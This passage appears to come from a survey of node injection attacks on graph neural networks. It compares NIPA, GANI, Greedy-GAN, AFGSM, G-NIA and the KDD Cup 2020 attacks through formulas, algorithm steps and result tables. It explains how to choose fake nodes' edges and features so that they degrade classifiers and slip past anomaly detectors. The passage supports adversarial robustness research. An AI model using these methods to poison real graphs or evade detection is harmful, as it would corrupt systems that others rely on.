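NIPA lowered accuracy the most on every network, but random edges, which require no learning, could produce much of the same drop. On Cora-ML, they account for 9.7 of the 15.6 percentage points. With 1% injected nodes, NIPA lowered accuracy there to 79.0%, while random edges left it at 84.0%.

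The ablation in the second-to-last row keeps the learned edges but assigns labels at random. Learning the labels as well lowered accuracy by a further 0.7 to 2.3 points, depending on the network and the number of injected nodes. In most cases this difference is smaller than the variation between runs, but it has the same sign in all 12 comparisons, so the effect is probably real but small. *Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective* describes NIPA as injecting "a batch of random nodes". That description fits the features but not the edges, which account for most of the advantage gained from learning.

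NIPA became stronger as the injected nodes' average degree rose from 3 to 10, and when Sun and colleagues deleted edges from the clean graph, which left the real nodes with fewer neighbours.

To argue that the attack is hard to notice, they compared statistics of the clean and poisoned graphs. With 1% injected nodes on Cora-ML, the number of triangles rose only from 1,558 to 1,566, and the Gini coefficient, which measures how unevenly nodes share the edges, from 0.397 to 0.404. With 10% on Citeseer, the average number of steps between two nodes fell from 9.3 to 7.4, which is a large change. (The Pubmed figures are odd. With 5% injected nodes, three of the five statistics equal the clean values to four decimal places, although they differ at 1% and 2%.)

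These statistics only describe the edges. They say nothing about the features, which are the easiest part of the attack to spot.

### How GANI makes features from a class

Earlier injection attacks could be spotted because the injected nodes had features of the wrong type or range, or all had the same degree. Fang and colleagues designed GANI to fix both problems. GANI sets an injected node's degree by copying that of a randomly chosen real node, up to a limit of twice the average degree. Common degrees are copied more often, so the degree distribution stays close to the original.

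For the features, GANI assigns the injected node a random class and counts how often each feature is non-zero among real nodes of that class. It then fills in only the most frequent features, as many as an average real node has. The value of feature $k$ for class $c$ is

$$x_k = \frac{\sum_{i:\, y_i = c} X_{ik}}{\left|\{\, i : y_i = c,\; X_{ik} \neq 0 \,\}\right|}$$

which is the average over only those nodes where the feature is present. If four papers in the class have the values 0, 0.2, 0 and 0.4 for a word, the injected node gets 0.3, where a plain mean would give 0.15. On binary data the result is always exactly 1. The same rule therefore produces valid binary features and continuous features in the normal range.

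But the rule has no randomness beyond the choice of class, so injected nodes of the same class have identical features. With 5% injected nodes, about 124 nodes share seven vectors on Cora, and about 986 share three on Pubmed. A search for exact duplicates would probably find most of the injected nodes. Fang and colleagues mention adding randomness as an option. The top words of a class also might never occur together in a real paper, and AFGSM's rule about pairs of words would forbid such combinations.

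### Choosing neighbours with a genetic algorithm

GANI chooses neighbours on a surrogate model, a two-layer GCN without the ReLU. It handles one injected node at a time:

1. It excludes real nodes of the injected node's own class, so that every new edge joins unlike nodes.
2. It tries each remaining node as a single neighbour and keeps the best half as candidates.
3. It draws 40 random sets of neighbours from the candidates.
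4. It creates new sets by swapping neighbours between two sets (*crossover*) or replacing one neighbour at random (*mutation*).
5. It scores each set by how many test nodes the surrogate misclassifies, favours the better sets, and returns to step 4, for up to 100 rounds.

A genetic algorithm needs no gradient, so it can use the count of errors directly instead of a smooth loss. The count causes a different problem here, because many sets of neighbours produce the same number of errors. GANI breaks ties by *node homophily*, the share of a node's neighbours that have its label, and prefers the set that lowers it most. (HAO's similarity term pushes in the opposite direction.)

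If a node has three neighbours, all with its own label, adding one with a different label lowers its homophily from 1 to 0.75. If it has nine neighbours with its own label, the same addition lowers its homophily only to 0.9. The tie-break therefore favours nodes with few links, which are also the easiest to misclassify. Fang and colleagues observed this preference in the poisoned graphs, which had fewer low-degree nodes than the clean ones.

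They ran GANI with 5% injected nodes on four networks, using the surrogate's predictions where the attacker lacks true labels. A GCN trained on the poisoned graph had these accuracies in per cent:

| Injected nodes | Cora | Citeseer | Cora-ML | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6 | 72.9 | 85.4 | 86.5 |
| Random features and neighbours | 83.0 | 72.5 | 85.0 | 86.5 |
| GANI's features, random neighbours | 83.0 | 72.3 | 84.9 | 86.3 |
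| Random features, GANI's neighbours | 79.5 | 70.7 | 81.5 | 83.6 |
| GANI | 77.3 | 70.3 | 80.8 | 83.9 |
| GANI with all true labels | 74.9 | 68.7 | 78.3 | 81.0 |

Nearly all the damage comes from the choice of neighbours. GANI's features add almost nothing when the neighbours are random. When the neighbours are well chosen, the features add about two points on Cora and less than one on Citeseer and Cora-ML, while on Pubmed random features do slightly better.

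A defence that deletes links between dissimilar nodes did little to stop GANI, which still lowered the defended model's accuracy on Cora from 83.6% to 78.4%. Some of a class's most frequent words probably also occur in other classes. If so, GANI's nodes would not be dissimilar enough from their neighbours to lose their links.

Fang and colleagues also report that GANI beat five other attacks in almost every test, but they had to adapt those attacks. For example, TDGIA normally optimises its features, but here it received features copied from real nodes. The comparison therefore supports GANI's way of choosing neighbours but doesn't show how its features compare with optimised ones. It also excludes NIPA because there was no official code for it.

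Both papers test on Cora-ML and Pubmed, with the same split of the nodes. At 5% injected nodes, NIPA lowered accuracy by 10.8 and 9.1 points, and GANI by 4.5 and 2.6. The gap is more likely due to NIPA's strong noise and the false labels it adds to the training data than to its reinforcement learning, because the random baselines differ just as clearly. Random edges lowered accuracy by 3.4 and 4.1 points in the NIPA experiments, but by at most 0.4 in the GANI experiments. GANI has no such noise, and its stated training objective adds no labels.

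### Suspiciously normal nodes

Fang and colleagues tested whether a defender could find the injected nodes using DOMINANT, an outlier detector that compresses each node's links and features, reconstructs them, and ranks nodes by reconstruction error. With 5% injected nodes, the list of nodes with the largest errors was as long as the number of injected nodes but included none of them.

Their other measure was the AUC, the probability that the detector ranks a random injected node as more suspicious than a random real one. Random guessing gives 0.5. DOMINANT scored 0.32 on Cora, 0.43 on Citeseer, 0.49 on Cora-ML and 0.20 on Pubmed.

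Fang and colleagues take these results as evidence that GANI is hard to notice, but the AUC of 0.20 on Pubmed is far enough below 0.5 to help with detection. The injected nodes there look more normal than real ones, as one might expect of hundreds of copies of a class average, since real nodes vary. A defender who reversed the ranking and looked for nodes that were too easy to reconstruct would score 0.80. This would not work on Cora-ML, and the defender would have to know to reverse the ranking.

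### What ordinary features cost, and what they buy

Lei and colleagues say that GANI's statistical features cause a significant decline in performance. The most direct evidence on the price of unoptimised features comes from *Let Graph be the Go Board* (2022), which introduced G2A2C, an attack that learns to generate features as well as edges. Its tests combined older methods of choosing edges with either their usual features or G2A2C's learned ones. Each target got one injected node with one edge, and the victim was an already trained GCN. The misclassification rates in per cent were:

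| Edges and features | Cora | Pubmed | Reddit | OGB-Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 18.4 | 21.9 | 8.5 | 24.3 |
| NIPA, own features | 18.6 | 21.9 | 12.5 | 25.9 |
| NIPA, learned features | 25.3 | 45.0 | 44.2 | 65.3 |
| Nettack, random features | 24.3 | 46.7 | 31.2 | 63.3 |
| Nettack, learned features | 27.4 | 53.6 | 63.2 | 78.6 |

NIPA did almost no damage in this test when it used its own features, but the test does not suit it. NIPA was built to poison training with many nodes, and its false labels have no effect on a model that is already trained. The Nettack rows are a fairer guide to the value of learned features, which added 3 points on Cora, where features are binary, and 7 to 32 points on the other three networks, where they are continuous. An attacker who does not optimise features therefore loses more when they are continuous.

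Ordinary features can make an attack more damaging when the defender filters out anomalous nodes, even if they weaken it on an undefended graph. Tao and colleagues tested G-NIA, a neural network trained to generate injected nodes, on a network of Amazon products. Without any defence, about 99% of the targets were misclassified. Five standard anomaly detectors found 98% of the injected nodes on average, and removing the detected nodes brought the misclassification rate down to no higher than on the clean graph. Adding HAO's similarity term lowered the detection rate only to 91%.

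But an attacker can also optimise for both goals at once. Tao and colleagues trained a second network to tell injected nodes from real ones by their features and surroundings, and penalised the attack whenever this network succeeded. With this version of G-NIA, the model still misclassified 55% to 57% of the targets in the product network after filtering. On ogbn-arxiv the rate was 33% to 35%, compared with about 30% on the clean graph. They did not test NIPA or GANI, so it is unknown how much damage statistical features would do after the same filters.

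*Node Injection Attack Based on Label Propagation Against Graph Neural Network* (2024), like GANI, assigns each injected node a class and takes feature values from real nodes of that class. But it uses the model's weights to favour the features that push neighbours most strongly towards that class, then selects among them at random so that injected nodes of the same class are not all identical.

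## Fake Node Attacks and AFGSM: binary features chosen by gradient

The fake-node attack of 2018 and AFGSM of 2020 both use the gradient of the attack objective to choose which words to give an injected node. Each word is a binary feature, which the attack adds by switching its entry from 0 to 1. The 2018 attack switches one entry at a time and recomputes the gradient after each change. AFGSM simplifies the model enough to find the words that help the attack with a single formula.

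### One edge and one word at a time

Wang, Cheng and colleagues call their basic method the Greedy attack. It starts from injected nodes that have no words and no links to other nodes, and repeats four steps until the budget runs out:

1. Compute the gradient of the objective for every possible new edge, including edges between injected nodes.
2. Add the missing edge with the largest gradient.
3. Compute the gradient for every feature of the injected nodes.
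4. Switch on the missing feature with the largest gradient.

With 68 injected nodes on Cora, step 1 compares about 189,000 entries and step 3 about 97,000. Backpropagation gives all the values in a step at once, so each round takes little computation. The attacker can also change the ratio of edges to words. For example, if the real graph has twice as many edge entries as feature entries, each round can add two edges and one word.

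The gradient gives little guidance for choosing the first edge, because an empty node has no features to send and the gradient reflects only how much a new edge would dilute the target's existing neighbours. The injected node's word features begin to matter once an edge connects it to the target's surroundings. *A Targeted Universal Attack on Graph Convolutional Network* (2020) also starts from empty fake nodes, but it first links each one to one existing node of the class that the attacker wants the model to predict, and then computes the features.

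The printed objective gives no gradient for correctly classified targets, so the code that produced the results below probably excluded the correct label from the maximum.

### Greedy-GAN: a second network that looks for fakes

Nothing in the Greedy attack keeps a fake node's words plausible. Wang, Cheng and colleagues therefore added a *discriminator*, a small neural network that reads one node's features and estimates whether the node is real or fake. The idea comes from generative adversarial networks, or GANs, in which two networks train against each other. The combined problem is

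$$\max_{V,\,A_I,\,X_I}\;\min_{D}\;\; J(A', X') + c\,L\bigl(D(X'), Y\bigr)$$

where:

- $J$ is the attack objective, which grows as the model does worse on the targets.
- $D$ is the discriminator, and $Y$ records which nodes are really fake.
- $L$ is the discriminator's cross-entropy loss, which is high when it confuses real and fake nodes.
- $c$ sets how much fooling the discriminator counts relative to fooling the classifier.

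Training the discriminator lowers $L$, while the attacker's changes raise it. In each round, the attacker makes 100 greedy changes to the injected nodes, and then the discriminator is updated 10 times. Unlike the Greedy attack, Greedy-GAN can also remove an edge or a word that it added earlier, if the gradient favours removal over any addition.

When $c$ is close to zero, the method behaves much like the Greedy attack with removals. A large $c$ produces realistic words that do less damage. The discriminator takes only features as input, so it cannot detect a node that has ordinary words but implausible links.

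### Results on Cora and Citeseer

In the main test, the attacker targeted 100 random nodes at once and added 2.5% fake nodes, about 68 on Cora and 83 on Citeseer, with an average of 10 links each. Wang, Cheng and colleagues ran this test on two versions of the GCN. One uses the usual *symmetric* normalisation, which divides by the degrees of both nodes on an edge. The other uses *row-wise* normalisation, which divides only by the receiving node's degree and so takes a plain mean.

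The table gives the model's percentage accuracy on the 100 targets. The last two rows give the F1 score of a separate fake-node detector. A score of 1 would mean that the detector flagged every fake node and no real ones.

| | Cora, row-wise | Cora, symmetric | Citeseer, row-wise | Citeseer, symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 84 | 81 | 76 | 73 |
| Random words and links | 77 | 79 | 68 | 69 |
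| Random words, links chosen by gradient | 53 | 61 | 55 | 47 |
| Greedy | 8 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Greedy-GAN | 5 | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Detector's F1 on Greedy | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Detector's F1 on Greedy-GAN | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.65 |

Choosing the words as well as the links cut accuracy from about 54% on average to between 3% and 8%. Features chosen this way contributed much more than GANI's class averages did.

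The budget was large, however. On Cora, 68 fake nodes with 10 links each add 680 edges. If most of these went to the 100 targets, each target gained more fake neighbours than the four real ones an average paper has. The random attack is a weak baseline because it spread its links over the whole graph, so most of them missed the targets.

Adding the discriminator weakened the attack only slightly on average. Accuracy averaged over the four columns was 4.5% under Greedy and 6% under Greedy-GAN, and Greedy-GAN did more damage in two of the columns. Wang, Cheng and colleagues suggest that the Greedy attack tends to get stuck, for example by trying to change the same edge repeatedly, and that the discriminator's loss smooths the search. With only 100 targets, the two methods differ by a handful of nodes.

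These results use $c = 0.1$. On Cora with row-wise normalisation, accuracy stayed between 4% and 8% for every $c$ up to 10, and rose to 33% when $c$ was 1,000. The attacker could apparently put much more weight on realism and still do almost as much damage. But the published F1 scores are only for $c = 0.1$, so it is unclear how much a larger weight would improve realism.

The detector is also weaker than one a real defender might use, because it was trained on randomly generated fake nodes rather than on the output of either attack. A defender who trained a detector on Greedy-GAN's output would probably catch more fake nodes.

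For a single target, the attacker added three fake nodes with about five links each. The Greedy attack reduced accuracy to between 8% and 11%, a success rate of about 90% when counting any wrong label as a success. Greedy-GAN was left out of this test because the discriminator would memorise the three fake nodes. With row-wise normalisation, combining random words with well-chosen links was almost as effective, reducing accuracy to 10% on Cora and 15% on Citeseer. With symmetric normalisation, the same combination left accuracy at about 55%.

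Forcing one particular wrong label is harder. The abstract reports an average success rate of 90% for single nodes, but the detailed results range from 73% to 90% depending on the class, with a mean of about 82%. On groups of 100 nodes, Greedy succeeded on 66% to 75% of the targets. Greedy-GAN ranged from 53% on Cora with symmetric normalisation, where Greedy reached 66%, to the headline figure of 78% on Citeseer with row-wise normalisation. Classes with few members were the hardest to force.

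Wang, Cheng and colleagues found that the targeted attack usually worked better when the fake nodes carried the label the attacker wanted. This is odd, because they describe these experiments as attacks without retraining, and a trained model does not use the labels of new nodes. Some retraining may have taken place.

They also tested poisoning directly by briefly retraining the GCN, for 50 epochs, on the graph with the fake nodes. After the attacks on 100 nodes, accuracy was still between 1% and 11%.

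The number of edges mattered more than the number of fake nodes. On Citeseer, adding 1% fake nodes reduced accuracy to 14% when each had 10 links and to 6% when each had 25. With 3% fake nodes and 10 links each, accuracy fell to 1%. The attack was least effective against well-connected targets. In one run on Citeseer, accuracy fell from 78% to 4% on papers with up to five links and from 100% to 50% on those with 11 to 20, but stayed at 100% on those with more than 20.

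Attacking the entire test set took far more edges. The attacker added 5% fake nodes and 10,000 edges, nearly twice as many edges as Cora has. Random fake nodes alone lowered accuracy on Cora to 34% and 42% under the two normalisations. Greedy lowered it to 11% and 15%, and Greedy-GAN to 11% and 25%. Averaged over both datasets, making the features realistic left accuracy about four points higher, compared with 1.5 points in the attack on 100 nodes.

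### AFGSM: reading the best words off the weights

The *fast gradient sign method*, or FGSM, began in 2014 as an attack on image classifiers. It computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by a small, fixed amount in the direction of the gradient's sign. A graph version, which appeared with Nettack in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, flips the edge with the most promising gradient and sets binary features according to their gradients' signs. For every edge it adds, it needs a gradient over the whole adjacency matrix, which has 225 million entries on a graph of 15,000 nodes.

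Wang, Luo and colleagues avoid that calculation in AFGSM, the approximate fast gradient sign method, by working out the gradient on paper. They first replace the GCN with a surrogate that has no ReLU or softmax:

$$Z = \hat{A}^2 X W$$

Here $W$ is a single weight matrix with a row for each word and a column for each class. Each entry is the score that the row's word adds to the column's class.

Now inject one node $v$, with feature vector $x$ and a vector $e$ that has a 1 for every real node it links to. Let $d_i$ be the degree of node $i$, counting its link to itself. Strictly, each new edge raises the degree of the real node at its other end. Wang, Luo and colleagues ignore that change, which is small in relation to most degrees in a large graph. The old part of the normalised adjacency matrix then stays as it was:

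$$\hat{A}' \approx \begin{bmatrix} \hat{A} & \hat{e} \\ \hat{e}^\top & 1/d_v \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \hat{e}_i = \frac{e_i}{\sqrt{d_v d_i}}$$

Squaring this matrix and multiplying by the features and weights gives the score of target $t$ for class $j$:

$$Z'_{tj} \approx [\hat{A}^2 X W]_{tj} \;+\; \hat{e}_t\,\hat{e}^\top X W_j \;+\; \Bigl(\hat{e}^\top \hat{A}_{\cdot t} + \frac{\hat{e}_t}{d_v}\Bigr)\, x^\top W_j$$

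where $W_j$ is column $j$ of $W$, and $\hat{A}_{\cdot t}$ is column $t$ of $\hat{A}$. The three terms are:

- the target's score before the attack
- the words of other real nodes, which now reach the target through the injected node
- the injected node's own words.

The score is linear in $x$. It is also linear in $e$ once the attacker has fixed the injected node's degree and decided whether to link it to the target.

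The attacker wants the correct class $y$ to score as far as possible below the strongest wrong class $c$ (no longer the discriminator's weight). With $w = W_y - W_c$, the gradient of that gap with respect to the new node's words is a positive number times $w$. The best choice for word $k$ is therefore

$$x_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } w_k < 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

That is, the attacker uses the words that count more for the wrong class than for the right one. Suppose the target is a paper on neural networks, and its strongest wrong class is genetic algorithms. With made-up weights, the rule gives:

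| Word | Weight for neural networks | Weight for genetic algorithms | Difference | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Learning | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Fitness | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 1 |
| Mutation | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.8 | 1 |

Ignoring the change in degrees does not affect this rule. Using exact degrees would change the number in front of $w$ but keep it positive, so every sign would stay the same. As long as $y$ and $c$ are fixed, the rule is exact for the linear surrogate.

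For an edge to a real node $i$ other than the target, the gradient is proportional to

$$\frac{e_t\, X_i w}{\sqrt{d_v d_i}} + \frac{[A + I]_{it}\; x^\top w}{d_i}$$

where $X_i$ is node $i$'s own feature vector. AFGSM adds the edges with the most negative values, as many as the injected node's degree allows. There are two ways for an edge to score well. If node $i$'s words favour the wrong class, an injected node linked to the target can pass them on. If node $i$ is one of the target's neighbours, the injected node's words reach the target by an extra route. Both effects are stronger when node $i$ has few links.

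The kind of edge AFGSM chooses depends on the injected node's degree. In the example, $x^\top w$ is −1.2, and two candidate papers each have degree 3. One is a real neighbour of the target and contains only the word "layer". The other is unconnected to the target and contains "fitness" and "mutation". If the injected node also has degree 3, the neighbour scores −0.17 and the unconnected paper −0.40, so AFGSM links to the unconnected paper. If the injected node has degree 10, the scores are −0.27 and −0.22, so AFGSM links to the neighbour.

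The approximation can affect edges, because a link to one of the target's neighbours also changes how much that neighbour sends to the target. AFGSM limits the error by updating the graph after each injected node.

### One pool of words for every injected node

The difference $w$ depends only on the model's weights and the two classes, not on the target's words, its neighbours or the nodes already injected. AFGSM therefore computes the list of useful words once, before injecting any nodes, and every injected node draws from it. Cora's seven topics give 42 ordered pairs of a right and a wrong class, so a fixed surrogate has at most 42 such lists across all targets.

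The list usually has more words than a paper would plausibly contain, because the sign rule accepts every word with a negative difference, however small. AFGSM therefore samples from the list, giving each injected node as many words as the average real node has. Sampling makes the injected nodes different from one another, but they do somewhat less damage because it ignores how harmful each word is. In the example, "mutation" is twice as harmful as "fitness" but no more likely to be chosen.

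The fixed number of words limits the attack. *Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks* (2021) ran a separate optimisation for every target on Citeseer. The GCN misclassified 95.0% of the targets when an injected node could have as many words as the real paper with the most words, and 87.0% when it could have only the average number.

The sampled words must also satisfy AFGSM's co-occurrence rule, which is meant to keep out strange combinations such as features that exclude each other. Two words can share an injected node only if they appear together in at least one real node. An attacker can check this with the matrix $X^\top X$, whose entry for two words is the number of real nodes that contain both. If an injected node already has five words, a sixth must appear with each of them in some real node, though not necessarily the same one.

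The choices therefore shrink as words are added to the node, and the first word can rule out more harmful ones later. The result is a list of words rather than readable text, but that was enough for later text-level attacks to return to binary features.

### Adding nodes all at once or one by one

Wang, Luo and colleagues compared AFGSM with three older attacks, Nettack, FGSM and Meta-attack, which they adapted to injection. Meta-attack, from 2019, calculates how a change to the graph would affect the weights the model learns from it. This requires second-order gradients, which take a lot of computation.

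There are two ways to adapt such an attack. In *one-time injection*, the attacker adds all the new nodes first, then optimises their edges and features together as if the nodes had always been in the graph. In *sequential injection*, the attacker adds and optimises one node before adding the next. Sequential injection also fixes each node's degree in advance, while one-time injection limits only the total number of edges.

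The tests used 50 targets per graph, all of them initially classified correctly: the 10 that the surrogate classified most confidently, the 10 it classified least confidently and 30 at random. For each target, the attacker added 10 nodes and 20 edges, and the model then retrained on the altered graph. The injected nodes had no labels. The GCN's accuracy on the targets, in per cent, was:

| Attack | Cora, one-time | Cora, sequential | Citeseer, one-time | Citeseer, sequential |
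|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.8 | 92.8 | 89.2 | 89.2 |
| Nettack | 32.4 | 31.6 | 24.8 | 25.2 |
| FGSM | 29.2 | 25.6 | 21.6 | 15.6 |
| Meta-attack | 18.8 | 24.8 | 10.4 | 12.0 |

FGSM did better with sequential injection and Meta-attack with one-time injection. Wang, Luo and colleagues suggest that because FGSM's gradient is only a rough guide, a limit on each node's edges stops the attack from wasting many of them on one node. Meta-attack's gradient is a better guide, so the attack can benefit from not having that limit.

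The one-time figures are for attacks that begin with all 10 nodes linked to the target. Wang, Luo and colleagues state that this starting point was best for every attack, but their FGSM results contradict this. With only half the nodes linked at the start, one-time FGSM reached 26.0% on Cora, almost the same as sequential FGSM. On Citeseer it reached 20.0%, and sequential injection was still more than four points better.

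### How well and how fast AFGSM works

AFGSM adds nodes sequentially. An adaptive version also retrains the surrogate after each one, which changes $W$ and therefore the pool of words. With the same budget of 10 nodes and 20 edges per target, and the better injection strategy for each older attack, the GCN's accuracies in per cent were:

| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | DBLP | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
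| None | 92.8 | 89.2 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| Random words and links | 86.8 | 77.2 | 71.2 | 84.8 |
| Nettack | 32.4 | 24.8 | 26.8 | 15.2 |
| FGSM | 25.6 | 15.6 | 26.0 | 12.0 |
| AFGSM | 30.4 | 22.4 | 25.2 | 15.6 |
| Adaptive FGSM | 20.8 | 11.2 | 24.0 | 11.6 |
| Adaptive AFGSM | 21.2 | 10.4 | 21.6 | 13.6 |
| Meta-attack | 18.8 | 10.4 | Too large | Too large |

Wang, Luo and colleagues describe AFGSM as similar to FGSM. It was weaker than Meta-attack by about five points on Cora and seven on Citeseer. An adaptive version that retrains the surrogate matched Meta-attack on Citeseer and came within 2.4 points of it on Cora.

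AFGSM was less effective against other kinds of model. On Cora, it cut a graph attention network's accuracy from 78.8% to 40.4%. The accuracy of DeepWalk, which learns from random walks along the links and ignores the words, fell only from 84.0% to 58.0%. Retraining the surrogate hardly helped in either case, perhaps because the surrogate is a linear GCN and more training does not make it resemble the other models.

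AFGSM's main advantage is speed. Wang, Luo and colleagues timed the attacks on parts of DBLP with 1,000 to 15,000 nodes. AFGSM's running time barely increased as the graph grew, while Meta-attack took up to 3,000 times as long and failed above 13,000 nodes. On parts of Reddit, a network of posts, FGSM could not handle more than 30,000 nodes on a machine with 128 GB of memory.

AFGSM ran on a part of Reddit with about 149,000 nodes and 5.2 million edges. It gave each target as many new edges as the target already had, using half that many injected nodes. The GCN's accuracy fell from 86.0% to 57.2%, while random injection had no effect. DeepWalk's accuracy fell from 96.0% to 89.2%. The attack chose only edges here, because Reddit's features are preprocessed numbers that an attacker could not easily set.

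On the smaller graphs, Wang, Luo and colleagues also gave the injected nodes words sampled from real nodes and let AFGSM choose only the edges. The attack still worked but was much weaker. Features matter more in injection attacks than in modification attacks, which can change only a few words on an existing node without making it stand out. Attacks that did not link any injected node directly to the target were also much less successful. Some social networks would impose that restriction, for example by letting users block requests from strangers.

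### AFGSM in later tests

Ten injected nodes are a lot for one target, and *Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks* allowed only one, with one edge, and did not retrain the victim. On Citeseer, AFGSM raised a GCN's misclassification rate from 22.0% to 84.6%. The paper's own method, G-NIA, reached 85.6%, and optimising separately for each target reached the 87.0% mentioned above. NIPA reached only 23.0% when its features had to be binary. The stronger results originally reported for NIPA probably came from the continuous noise in its features, since the 2021 paper could reproduce them only without the conversion to binary.

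The formula works much better on a GCN than on other models. In the same test, AFGSM reached 57.1% on a graph attention network, while G-NIA reached 73.7%. When the attacker did not know the victim model's type and designed the attack on a GCN, AFGSM reached only 38.6%, slightly above G-NIA's 36.5%. AFGSM took about 0.03 seconds per attack on Reddit, 10 times as long as G-NIA's trained network but far less than the 1.17 seconds for a separate optimisation.

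*Let Graph be the Go Board* found AFGSM much weaker on Citeseer, again with one node and one edge. The GCN misclassified 38.6% of the targets under AFGSM, compared with 21.1% on the clean graph. On Cora, the rate rose from 18.4% to 26.3%. The two papers used different parts of Citeseer and different training splits, and they gave the attacker different knowledge of the victim. It is unclear which of these differences explains the 46-point gap. Even in the less favourable test, AFGSM did more damage than G-NIA on all four graphs with binary features. On continuous features, where AFGSM can still only switch entries to 1, it served mainly as a baseline for newer methods.

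In July 2026, Lan and Yuan still tested on Cora and Citeseer with one injected node and one edge, but did not use AFGSM as a baseline. Their method made a GCN misclassify 63.8% of the targets on Cora and 74.0% on Citeseer, up from 19.8% and 31.6% on the clean graphs. It resembles AFGSM in that it picks the victim model's second most likely class and steers the injected node's features towards the average features of that class. Removing this guidance weakened the attack more than removing any other component. The method has more freedom than AFGSM because its features are fractions between 0 and 1, while AFGSM's word features are strictly binary.

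## KDD Cup 2020: a competition with continuous features

The fake-node attack of 2018 and AFGSM chose words from a dictionary, and the models they attacked had no special protection. Both conditions changed with KDD Cup 2020, run by the KDD data-mining conference as its annual contest. In one of the four tracks that year, teams attacked a citation graph by injecting nodes with continuous features, and rival teams built models to withstand them. The competition platform BienData sponsored the track, and insideHPC's *KDD 2020 Invites Top Data Scientists To Compete* (2020) puts the total reward at $19,000.

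### The task and its rules

The graph came from AMiner, an academic search engine, and has 659,574 papers and 2,878,577 citation links. Each paper belongs to one of 18 classes and has 100 features, which come from word embeddings of its title. The organisers published the classes of 609,574 papers and used the other 50,000 as targets. They later released the graph and the best entries as THUDM's *GIAAD*.

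An attacker had to stay within these limits:

- at most 500 injected nodes
- at most 100 edges on each, to real papers or to other injected nodes
- feature values between −2 and 2.

The rules allowed feature values slightly beyond those of any real paper and set no other condition on features. AFGSM's check on which words occur together has no counterpart for title embeddings.

The size of the graph ruled out some earlier methods. Its full adjacency matrix has about 435 billion entries and would take 1.7 terabytes at four bytes per entry. The Greedy attack of 2018 compares every possible new edge before it adds one, which here means about 330 million comparisons for each of up to 50,000 edges. NIPA was also too slow. Attackers therefore had good reason to choose edges by a simple rule and use their computing time on the features.

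Teams trained their defences on the clean graph, and the injected nodes arrived only at test time, so false labels like NIPA's were useless. All attacks also targeted the same trained weights, so random variation in training could not favour one attack over another.

Attackers did not know which models they would face, and each attack had to work against many of them. Features that exploit a quirk of the surrogate model are of little use if other models lack that quirk or delete the injected nodes before predicting.

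### Scoring against many opponents

AINLP's *KDD Cup历年比赛介绍合集* (2020), a collection of KDD Cup task descriptions, describes a competition with two stages. Teams first submitted altered graphs meant to lower the accuracy of baseline models. Then every team submitted an attack and a defence, and the organisers matched every attack against every defence to produce the final ranking.

The code that THUDM released computes two scores for each attack. One is the plain average of all the defences' accuracies, and the other, named the attack score, averages only the three highest. Each defence likewise gets its average accuracy over all attacks and over the three most damaging ones.

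Zou and colleagues mainly use a weighted average, with weights that came with the competition's dataset:

$$s_{\text{weighted}} = \sum_{i=1}^{12} w_i s_i, \qquad s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots \ge s_{12}$$

Here $s_i$ is the accuracy of the $i$-th best of 12 defences under the attack. The weights $w_i$ are 0.24, 0.18, 0.12, 0.10, 0.08, 0.07, 0.06, 0.05, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, so the three best defences carry 54% of the total. Because the order depends on accuracy under attack, a model that collapses drops to the bottom and hardly counts. Suppose that all 12 defences start at 68%:

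| Effect of the attack | Plain average | Top three | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One defence falls to 20% | 64.0 | 68.0 | 67.5 |
| All 12 fall to 64% | 64.0 | 64.0 | 64.0 |

The plain average treats these attacks as equal, while the other two scores reward only the attack that hurts every model.

insideHPC's *KDD 2020 Recognizes Winning Teams of 24th Annual KDD Cup* (2020) lists SPEIT in first place, ADVERSARIES in second and DaftStone, a team of one, in third. The rank of SPEIT's attack depended heavily on the score used. When Zou and colleagues tested 28 submitted attacks against the 12 best defences, it came fifth by plain average, ninth by weighted average and 27th by the top-three score. SPEIT's overall win probably owed a lot to its defence.

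### Random edges, optimised features

According to Zou and colleagues, most teams spread their edges evenly, so that each target received the same number of links.

SPEIT's attack also leaves the edges largely to chance. The version in GRB, the software library of the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, works as follows:

1. Record a surrogate model's predictions for the targets, as a substitute for the hidden labels.
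2. Link the injected nodes to targets at random.
3. Set all injected features to zero.
4. Change the features in the direction that raises the surrogate's loss on the targets. The step uses Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each feature.
5. Reset any value outside the allowed range to the nearest limit, and return to step 4.

This is close to projected gradient descent on the features, with edges that never change after step 2.

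The library offers three ways to place the edges. The simplest chooses each injected node's targets independently. Under the Cup's limits, this would leave about 37% of the targets with no link, while others would get several. A more even method links each target to one injected node that is still below its edge limit, then uses any spare edges to connect injected nodes to each other.

The most elaborate option arranges the injected nodes in two layers. Of 500 nodes, 450 link to up to 90 targets each, and the other 50 link only to those 450. The features of the 50 can reach a target in two steps, so a two-layer model will pick them up. But at most 40,500 of the 50,000 targets get a link.

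Zheng and colleagues tested SPEIT's attack again in 2021, on the same citation graph but with the test papers hidden during training. Across ten models, most of them defended, the attack lowered the benchmark's weighted accuracy from 68.11% to 66.89%. Injecting nodes with random features lowered it to 67.34%, so optimising the features reduced accuracy by a further 0.45 percentage points.

*Graph Adversarial Attacks and Defense* (Pham, Pham and Dang, 2020) describes one team's whole entry. The team also placed edges at random first and then optimised the features by gradient. This attack cut the accuracy of a two-layer surrogate GCN from 60% to 30%. For its defence, the team filtered and normalised the features, trained several GCNs, and kept those that were most accurate and most robust to its own attack.

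The resulting model had 68% accuracy on validation data. When Pham and colleagues added their own fake nodes, 89% of its predictions for the targets stayed the same, so the attack could have reduced accuracy on them by at most 11 percentage points. This test favoured the model because they had used the same kind of attack to select it. A rival's attack might have changed more predictions.

### How the defences worked

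Most of the 12 best defences combined a standard graph neural network with simple precautions. THUDM lists filtering, feature normalisation and sampling as the common ones.

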